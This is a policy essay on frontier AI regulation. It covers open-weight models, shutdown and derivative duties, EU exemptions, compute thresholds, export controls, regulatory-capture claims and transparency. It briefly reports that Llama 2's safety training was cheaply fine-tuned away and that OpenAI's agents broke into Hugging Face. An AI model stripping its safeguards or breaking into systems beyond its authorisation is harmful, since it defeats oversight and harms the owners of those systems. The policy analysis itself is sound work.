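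Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the model. Anyone with modest computing power can fine-tune it, or train it a little further on new data, until it stops refusing dangerous requests. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy, or made them responsible for every altered version, could ban open models without mentioning them, because developers could reliably comply only by keeping the weights private.

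### Shutdown and derivatives in SB 1047

As introduced in February 2024, Wiener's bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer controlled by "a person". It was unclear whether that person was the developer or anyone who had downloaded the weights. By April the bill, as printed in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exempted a developer from many duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or would come close to one, even allowing for changes made after training. A developer about to publish its weights cannot know what strangers will do with them, so it could hardly have claimed the exemption.

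Legislators softened this language in stages. Under a later draft from the California Legislature, the developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" instead. By the middle of the year, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the shutdown duty applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them, so it no longer covered a modified copy on somebody else's server. Amendments proposed in a California State Assembly committee made the bill stricter in other ways, deleting the exemption altogether and adding a requirement for outside audits from 2028.

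In August Wiener accepted a further amendment, under which anyone who spent more than $10 million on a large fine-tuning run would become the developer of the resulting model, with the duties that came with that role. The original developer would remain responsible for cheaper modifications, including nearly all those that remove safeguards. It would have to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm, a standard from negligence law, but would not have to guarantee safety.

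The final bill still required the original developer to plan for later modification of its model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer's safety protocol had to address the possibility that someone would alter the model, or use it to build another, in a way that could cause critical harm. The legal blog Inside Global Tech summarised the bill as also requiring protections against "unsafe modifications" before training began. A closed developer could have met that duty by guarding its weights, but it is much harder to say what an open developer would have had to do, and a court might not have settled the question until after a disaster.

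Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, made the best-known academic case against the bill in *Fortune* that August. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that its maker might have to delete, and that students could not learn the field without open models to study. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, raised concerns on behalf of open-source developers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill and answered Li in the same magazine.

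The bill had been amended before Li wrote and no longer required anyone to delete copies outside the developer's control, so that part of her argument was out of date. Her point about students was stronger. The bill would have affected universities mainly as users of models that companies such as Meta gave away, and a cautious company might have stopped giving them away even if a court would eventually have found its conduct reasonable. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows whether that would have happened.

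### What the adopted laws do

California, New York and Illinois left the duties on shutdown and derivative models out of the laws they passed. Under those laws, a company that publishes a frontier model's weights must provide the same safety framework and incident reports as a company that keeps them private.

The European rules cover much smaller models. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act partly offsets this with exemptions for research and for free and open-source releases. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's community pages, explains these exemptions. Open developers need not keep the technical documentation that other providers owe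 to regulators and to businesses building on the model. Those based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. All open developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information and must not charge for the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires companies with very many users to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have contained a user limit of that kind, so a model that most people call open can fall outside the exemption.

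The exemption does not lift the extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. The developer of such an open model would therefore have to report serious incidents involving it, even though the developer cannot see who uses it. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 x 10^25 operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The biggest Chinese models, including any with public weights, therefore come under the stricter European rules, but none comes near the American threshold.

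The EU also has a rule for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the threshold as one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 x 10^25 operations, a third would cost roughly $10 million on the assumptions in the next table, close to Wiener's threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less, so a student who adapts a published model does not become its provider.

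### Why academics rarely reach the thresholds

Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip from 2023 to 2025, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use. In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from one another, so a realistic rate is about 3.5 x 10^14. Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, 3.8 x 10^25 operations in about 31 million chip-hours, work out to 3.4 x 10^14 operations a second per chip. The table uses a rate of 3.5 x 10^14 and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out salaries, failed runs and the cost of collecting data.

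| Threshold | Where it applies | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | EU, general-purpose model | 79,000 | $160,000 | 3 days |
| 10^25 operations | EU, presumed systemic risk | 7.9 million | $16 million | 11 months |
| 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois | 79 million | $160 million | 9 years |

A university laboratory would need an exceptionally large grant to pay for a training run at the American threshold. Cheaper and faster chips will lower the cost, but even at a tenth of the price the run would cost $16 million.

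The $500 million revenue test protects universities less well than start-ups, because a large research university can take in billions of dollars a year. New York's exemption for academic research at accredited universities therefore adds some protection, at least on paper. California's SB 53 appears to have no matching clause. It also adds the operations used in later fine-tuning to those used in a model's original training, so a university that adapted an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations might arguably have the full total counted as its own. No court has considered the question.

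European academics are much more likely to cross a legal threshold, since a three-day run on 1,000 chips would make their model general-purpose. The research exemption covers them while they experiment. If they then release the model publicly, they may also need the open-source exemption, and they would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These duties take up researchers' time, but European lawmakers adopted them mostly because authors and publishers wanted to know whose work developers had used, and fear of catastrophe played little part.

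### The marginal-risk test and federal policy

American officials have mostly judged open weights by marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out how to assess it. An analyst first names a specific threat, such as phishing emails that imitate a colleague. She estimates how much of that harm already occurs without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, cope with it. She then looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added harm, and states her assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies reviewed in the paper had skipped some of these steps.

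Suppose 20 out of 100 amateur hackers could break into a test network using a search engine and a commercial chatbot, and 23 could do it with a new open model. The marginal risk is the extra three. Reporting only that 23 hackers succeeded would greatly overstate what the release changed. SB 1047 partly reflected this idea by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

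The test can understate risk when releases follow one another quickly. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases could each add three hackers and look harmless, although together they add thirty. A closed chatbot is also an imperfect baseline because its owner can cut off an abuser, and nobody can cut off a copy of an open model. An analyst can reduce both problems by fixing the baseline at an earlier date and counting the lost ability to cut off abusers as part of the risk.

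Events in 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Nobody can say how much of the damage DeepSeek's openness caused without knowing what else those hackers could have used. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers because commercial models had blocked the work, according to *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A full accounting of marginal risk would subtract such benefits.

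The Biden administration applied the test and decided against restrictions. In a 2023 executive order, it had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, to study open weights. In its July 2024 report, the agency found too little evidence to justify limits and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

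In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted chip exports but also created the first American export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more to most countries. The department excluded published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Controlling those weaker models would have achieved little, since anyone could download a better one. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, days before most of its requirements became binding.

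Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was even more favorable to open models. It let developers decide whether to release them, encouraged them as a matter of national strategy, and proposed giving academics better access to computing power. Over these two years, federal officials did not restrict open models, whether they took catastrophic risk seriously or dismissed it.

### American proposals in 2026

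By the summer of 2026, Chinese companies were producing most of the leading open models, and Washington grew more wary. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models on national security grounds to a blanket ban. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices.

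Opponents organised quickly. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter citing a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. In a separate letter, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked lawmakers to avoid premature limits, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it later. Many of these signatories sell chips or access to open models, so they benefit when such models spread.

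Officials' complaints were largely about intellectual property and competition. Several American companies accused Chinese rivals of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. A ban would harm start-ups and researchers who rely on these models, but critics could not fairly blame most of that harm on worry about human extinction.

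The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a much clearer case of catastrophe-driven policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. Developers would need federal approval to build or distribute certain advanced models, and a new department could order dangerous systems modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. An order to make a published model inoperative would run into the same difficulty as SB 1047's original shutdown clause, but this bill also carries criminal penalties. The bill remained in committee.

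Anthropic's private draft of a federal law is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt the release or use of a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. A judge could block an open release in advance under such a law, but an order to stop using the model would do little once people had copies.

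### China's export controls

China has gone further than the United States, because part of its plan took effect immediately. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Their notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), required exporters to register any transfer of a listed technology from that day. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts licensing model weights to a foreign user among the transfers that need registration.

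ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that under the proposed rules an exporter would need a licence for the weights and core technology of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations. In October, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the training threshold, and four met the parameter threshold. The ranking test is the broadest because evaluators may rank models on overall performance, safety, training efficiency, volume of use and other measures, so a fairly small model could qualify by being unusually efficient.

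On their own, these tests would cover many of the open models that the rest of the world uses. But the ministries exempted technology that is already public, and they promised automatic licences for companies that publish AI technology as open source. The commerce ministry told reporters that approval is more or less immediate on filing, according to answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Foreign customers may use a restricted model over the internet without an export licence, while publishing the model requires a filing, so companies have a mild reason to keep their weights private. The ministries would ban outright the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

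It is too early to know how the system will work. In October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), but neither company had confirmed it. In late November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said that the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both still unsettled.

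Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models after the proposal, and that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. No company gave the law as its reason. Alibaba's decision looks like the first cancelled open release of the kind critics feared, but commercial interest explains it at least as well as the law does. Alibaba had also kept earlier flagship models, such as Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025, long before the ministries proposed anything.

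Beijing's motives are mixed. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and to stop hackers from attacking critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting Chinese intellectual property, and the ban on exporting hacking tools as mainly about state security. Of the measures adopted so far, this one comes closest to restricting open weights out of official concern about losing control of AI, but the government has promised to approve open releases almost automatically.

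### Releases and the gap with closed models

Open-weight models have moved closer to the leading closed models, when they should have fallen further behind if safety policy had been holding them back. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the first open-weight model widely seen as comparable to GPT-4, arrived in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the closed model it resembled. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in late 2025, and Kapoor and Narayanan described it as a few months at most in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The gap varies by skill, however. The Decoder noted in July that even Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

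This is weaker evidence about the American statutes than it may appear, because most of the narrowing happened before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and came largely from Chinese companies beyond the practical reach of a California regulator. American developers have become more hesitant to release open weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced as its models approached superintelligence. OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model in years for extra safety tests and released it that August. Those were the companies' own decisions, and keeping a valuable model private also makes commercial sense.

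No developer appears to have publicly cancelled an open release because of a frontier safety law. The nearest Western example is still Meta's decision, in its dispute over European privacy law, to keep its open-weight multimodal models out of the EU. The Llama 3.2 licence withheld rights to the image-reading versions from people and companies based in the EU, so European researchers lost access to models their American colleagues could download.

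Restrictions on computing power may soon have a larger effect on open models than any rule about weights. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to some overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The next flagship model from Zhipu, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, could be delayed until 2027 or later, according to a source quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

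## Do frontier safety rules favour the largest AI companies?

Legislators have repeatedly weakened frontier safety rules to meet industry objections, but there is little sign so far that the rules protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Critics who speak of regulatory capture usually argue that leading companies frighten legislators with talk of catastrophe, and that legislators respond with expensive requirements that only already rich companies can afford to meet.

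The charge goes back to May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. He added that the rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers from innovating. OpenAI would have been among the first to hold a licence. A month later Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, compared the campaign for regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists sincerely supported and bootleggers profited from. He cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman,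 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Andreessen and LeCun had interests of their own, since Andreessen's firm owned stakes in companies that new rules might burden and Meta was giving its models away.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, revived the charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, let outside evaluators work in their offices, and ask the government to mediate so that their talks would not break antitrust law. Sacks called this a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) added that Amodei had asked for audits, a fixed cost that a large company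 absorbs easily, and had left out product liability, which costs a company more as its product does more.

An accusation of capture can mean that companies asked for the rules, that they shaped the details, or that the rules raised their rivals' costs. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can ask for a law that costs start-ups nothing, and a law that every large company opposed can still hurt start-ups.

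### Which companies asked for the rules

| Bill | Support | Opposition, or efforts to weaken it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Elon Musk, who owned xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, the trade group TechNet | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Anthropic | Chamber of Progress and other trade groups; CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce unless amended; OpenAI | Enacted |
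| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, at signing | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, American Innovators Network | Enacted, then rewritten |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic | No leading developer, as far as is known | Enacted |
| HB 286, Utah (2026) | No leading developer, as far as is known | The White House | Died in the state Senate |

Until 2026 most of the leading companies fought these bills. Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to LAist, and Meta predicted that it would deter innovation. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because it has the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons. The Decoder reported that two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel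 Kokotajlo, pointed out that Altman had publicly supported regulation.

Musk backed the bill and said that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, according to Fortune (2024). His company xAI was about a year old, so he was hardly an incumbent protecting a lead. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei's judgement that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill, according to The Nation (2024).

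The history of SB 53 counts against Sacks's charge, even though Anthropic was the only major developer to back the bill, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the state Senate had passed it 37 to 0 before Anthropic announced its support that September. Most state AI bills also have nothing to do with frontier safety.

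In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already had the federal agreement. SB 53 as enacted lets the state accept federal rules as equivalent for incident reports, which is much less than OpenAI requested.

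The companies' public positions changed in 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other bills, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 within hours, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system under which independent organisations assess AI models, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor.

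OpenAI went further when it supported Illinois' SB 315, which does require audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that this pleasantly surprised him. Lehane now also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, although *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against it.

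No large developer is known to have asked for Utah's HB 286. Broadband Breakfast reports that after it cleared a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that the bill was unfixable. The White House was intervening in a state legislature in favour of less regulation, though the same administration had accused a company of capturing state legislatures.

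### How companies changed the rules

The evidence that companies shaped the laws is much stronger. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the changes legislators made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incidents to cases where someone is harmed, which helps explain why the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

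New York's bill was weakened in much the same way. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Trade groups pressed Governor Hochul to reject it, and Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying in the state on bills of this kind, as Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found. Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with one that nearly copied SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The ban on risky releases was dropped, and the fines fell to a tenth of their original size. Lobbying probably contributed,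 though Hochul also had her own reason to want the two states' laws to match.

One documented lobbying position would clearly have hurt small developers. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet jointly objected that SB 53 put its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a warning about company-size thresholds from the governor's expert group. The argument is reasonable on safety grounds, but it is in tension with CCIA's more recent complaint that state AI rules burden smaller businesses most. Legislators kept the exemption for smaller companies.

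In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, his reply to Sacks, Amodei (2025) said that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption and proposed an early version of it. He had told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". He may have had tactical reasons, but a company trying to impose costs on start-ups would not begin by exempting them.

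Companies have mostly used their influence to lighten their own duties. That is also capture, but it harms members of the public who wanted protection and does not harm start-ups. Researchers have tended to worry about this kind. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and found that they mainly worried industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 described companies setting the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. Interviews can show what informed people suspect, but they cannot measure how much any company changed a law.

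A month after Altman's Senate testimony, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Challengers try to shape the rules too. Later in 2023, the French start-up Mistral lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models.

Some of this influence is hard to avoid because governments know less about the technology than its makers do. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that rules written without the industry's expertise might not work or might cause harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, said in the same article that officials should collect information from companies without letting them write the rules.

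By October 2026 Anthropic had drafted its own AI safety bill and circulated it in Congress. The bill would let developers pay their independent evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would also override certain state laws. The sharpest complaints came from people who want stricter regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives regulators almost no power to write new rules and less power to shut models down in an emergency.

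Bullock also suggested that those gaps might have an innocent explanation, since a hostile president could abuse such powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, promised to revise the section on state laws and said that the draft did not affect liability under state common law. That partly answers the Townhall columnist's point about liability, at least for Anthropic. But OpenAI had backed a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

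The White House accord of September 2026 was even less demanding for the companies, because nobody can fine a signatory for skipping the audits it promised. Without legal force, the accord cannot stop a start-up from releasing a model. It could still help the signatories if large customers began to require it, or if Congress used it as a reason to delay binding law. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) cites the financial collapse of 2007–08 as a reason to doubt that an industry will police itself.

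### Competitors, market shares and prices

If safety rules were raising costs for the largest companies' rivals, new developers should have become rarer after the rules arrived, and customers should have faced fewer suppliers or higher prices. The best available figures stop before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they show the market as it was before the American laws. Nobody has yet published comparable figures for the period since.

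Many developers entered that market. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025. Some came from companies founded in 2023, including xAI. Other start-ups left the market. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Adept that June, and Google hired those of Character.AI in August. No frontier statute applied to any of the three start-ups. Adept explained that continuing to build its own models would have meant focusing much of its attention on raising money.

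Market shares tell a mixed story. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates how businesses divide their spending on access to language models.

| Supplier | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

The market leader changed, which seldom happens in a protected market, but the three companies' combined share grew. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. For these three, the sum rose from 2,693 in 2023 to 2,770 in 2025. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so this one already was before any state had a frontier law.

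OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (fragments of text sent to the model) for GPT-4 at its launch and $1.25 for GPT-5 in August 2025, a fall of 96%. Companies sheltered from competition would have had less reason to cut prices so much. But better chips and algorithms explain much of the fall, so prices alone are not enough to judge how hard the companies were competing.

The cost of computing explains the small number of suppliers better than any safety rule does. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The hypothetical $2 million compliance bill is small beside the roughly $160 million in chips for one training run at the American threshold. The Townhall columnist reports that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025 and sees those losses as a motive for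 seeking protection. They are a motive, but they also show how much money a newcomer needs even before any cost of regulation.

Export controls on chips are a better example for critics, since they could delay the next models from Zhipu and Moonshot. Amodei has campaigned for tighter controls, arguing that they are needed to keep the Chinese Communist Party from winning the race to the AI frontier. Whatever his motive, his company would gain commercially from them. But officials adopted the controls mainly because of rivalry with China, so they are poor evidence about rules meant to prevent catastrophe.

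### Thresholds and licences

Defenders of the state laws answer the charge of regulatory capture by pointing to the thresholds, which spare smaller companies most or all of the duties. Critics reply that governments can lower a threshold once it exists. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained to Wiener that SB 1047 would, from 2027, let a new state agency redefine the covered models with no limits on its discretion. But amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust its definitions by regulation, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass.

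So far legislators have raised the thresholds. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the pseudonymous commentator amuse, says the FRONTIER Act would reserve its strictest tier for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

A fixed threshold can still catch more companies as they grow. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer training a model with 10^25 operations today would pass 10^26 in about 20 months. Under SB 53, it would then be in only the lighter tier unless its revenue had also passed $500 million.

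Stricter duties could favour the largest companies more. OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training, and has said that its own new safeguards at that stage caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extending such duties to more companies could shield OpenAI from competition, but that the protections might still be necessary.

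Under licensing, unlike any rule now in force, a company could not proceed until somebody approved. The Townhall columnist cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier. No American state requires an AI developer to obtain such approval, but several proposals come close. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for government power to block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license private organisations to assess the largest developers.

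In each case, the harm to a small company would depend on the supply of evaluators. The commentator amuse imagines a regime with three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for an appointment. Since open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a challenger that waited nine months would release a model that was already out of date. An established company could keep selling its previous model in the meantime. Exempting small companies would remove this problem only until they became good enough to compete.

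Sacks objects that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and that Amodei has suggested as an embedded evaluator, is entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. Independence standards like those in AB 1405 address that concern, but each added requirement reduces the number of eligible evaluators and lengthens the wait for an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office review the assessor market every year for capacity, independence and barriers to entry. A start-up waiting for an evaluation might run out of money before Congress acted on the findings.

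## Have safety concerns made AI more secret and harder to access?

AI companies publish less about how they build their models than they did in 2020, and more about the dangers those models pose. Commercial interest explains most of the decline in published detail. Critics have a stronger case about access, because in 2026 companies began to reserve their most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers, and the US government would not publish the rules it wrote for reviewing unreleased models.

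### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and described the mix of text used to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the new model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

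Describing the training method would help competitors catch up, but it would also help reckless developers and hostile states, so OpenAI could protect its lead while sincerely claiming to protect the public. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* in the week of the launch that safety was not yet as salient a reason for secrecy as competition, though he expected that to change. His admission is credible because it did nothing to improve OpenAI's image.

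Outside researchers had to guess how GPT-4 was built. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) found almost none of the details needed to understand GPT-4's architecture. Using published scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the amount of text it needs for training, the paper calculated that a conventional model of the size it considered would have needed about 28 trillion tokens, some 60 times what had been available for GPT-3. It therefore speculated that GPT-4 used a different design, in which only part of the network processes each request.

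Along with the report, OpenAI published a system card describing the risks its testers had found and what the company had done about them. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, this influenced the rest of the industry by setting a precedent for presenting test scores, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together.

### What the transparency index measured

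*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, is the best measure of what developers reveal. It scored ten companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information a company disclosed. The indicators covered the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. For the first edition, the researchers collected public information, scored it and let the companies contest the results. The average score was 37 out of 100.

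*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 developers to report on themselves, and 14 did. Scores rose by 6 to 7 points in each of the three areas, which brought the average to 58. Part of the rise came from companies publishing information for the first time at the researchers' request.

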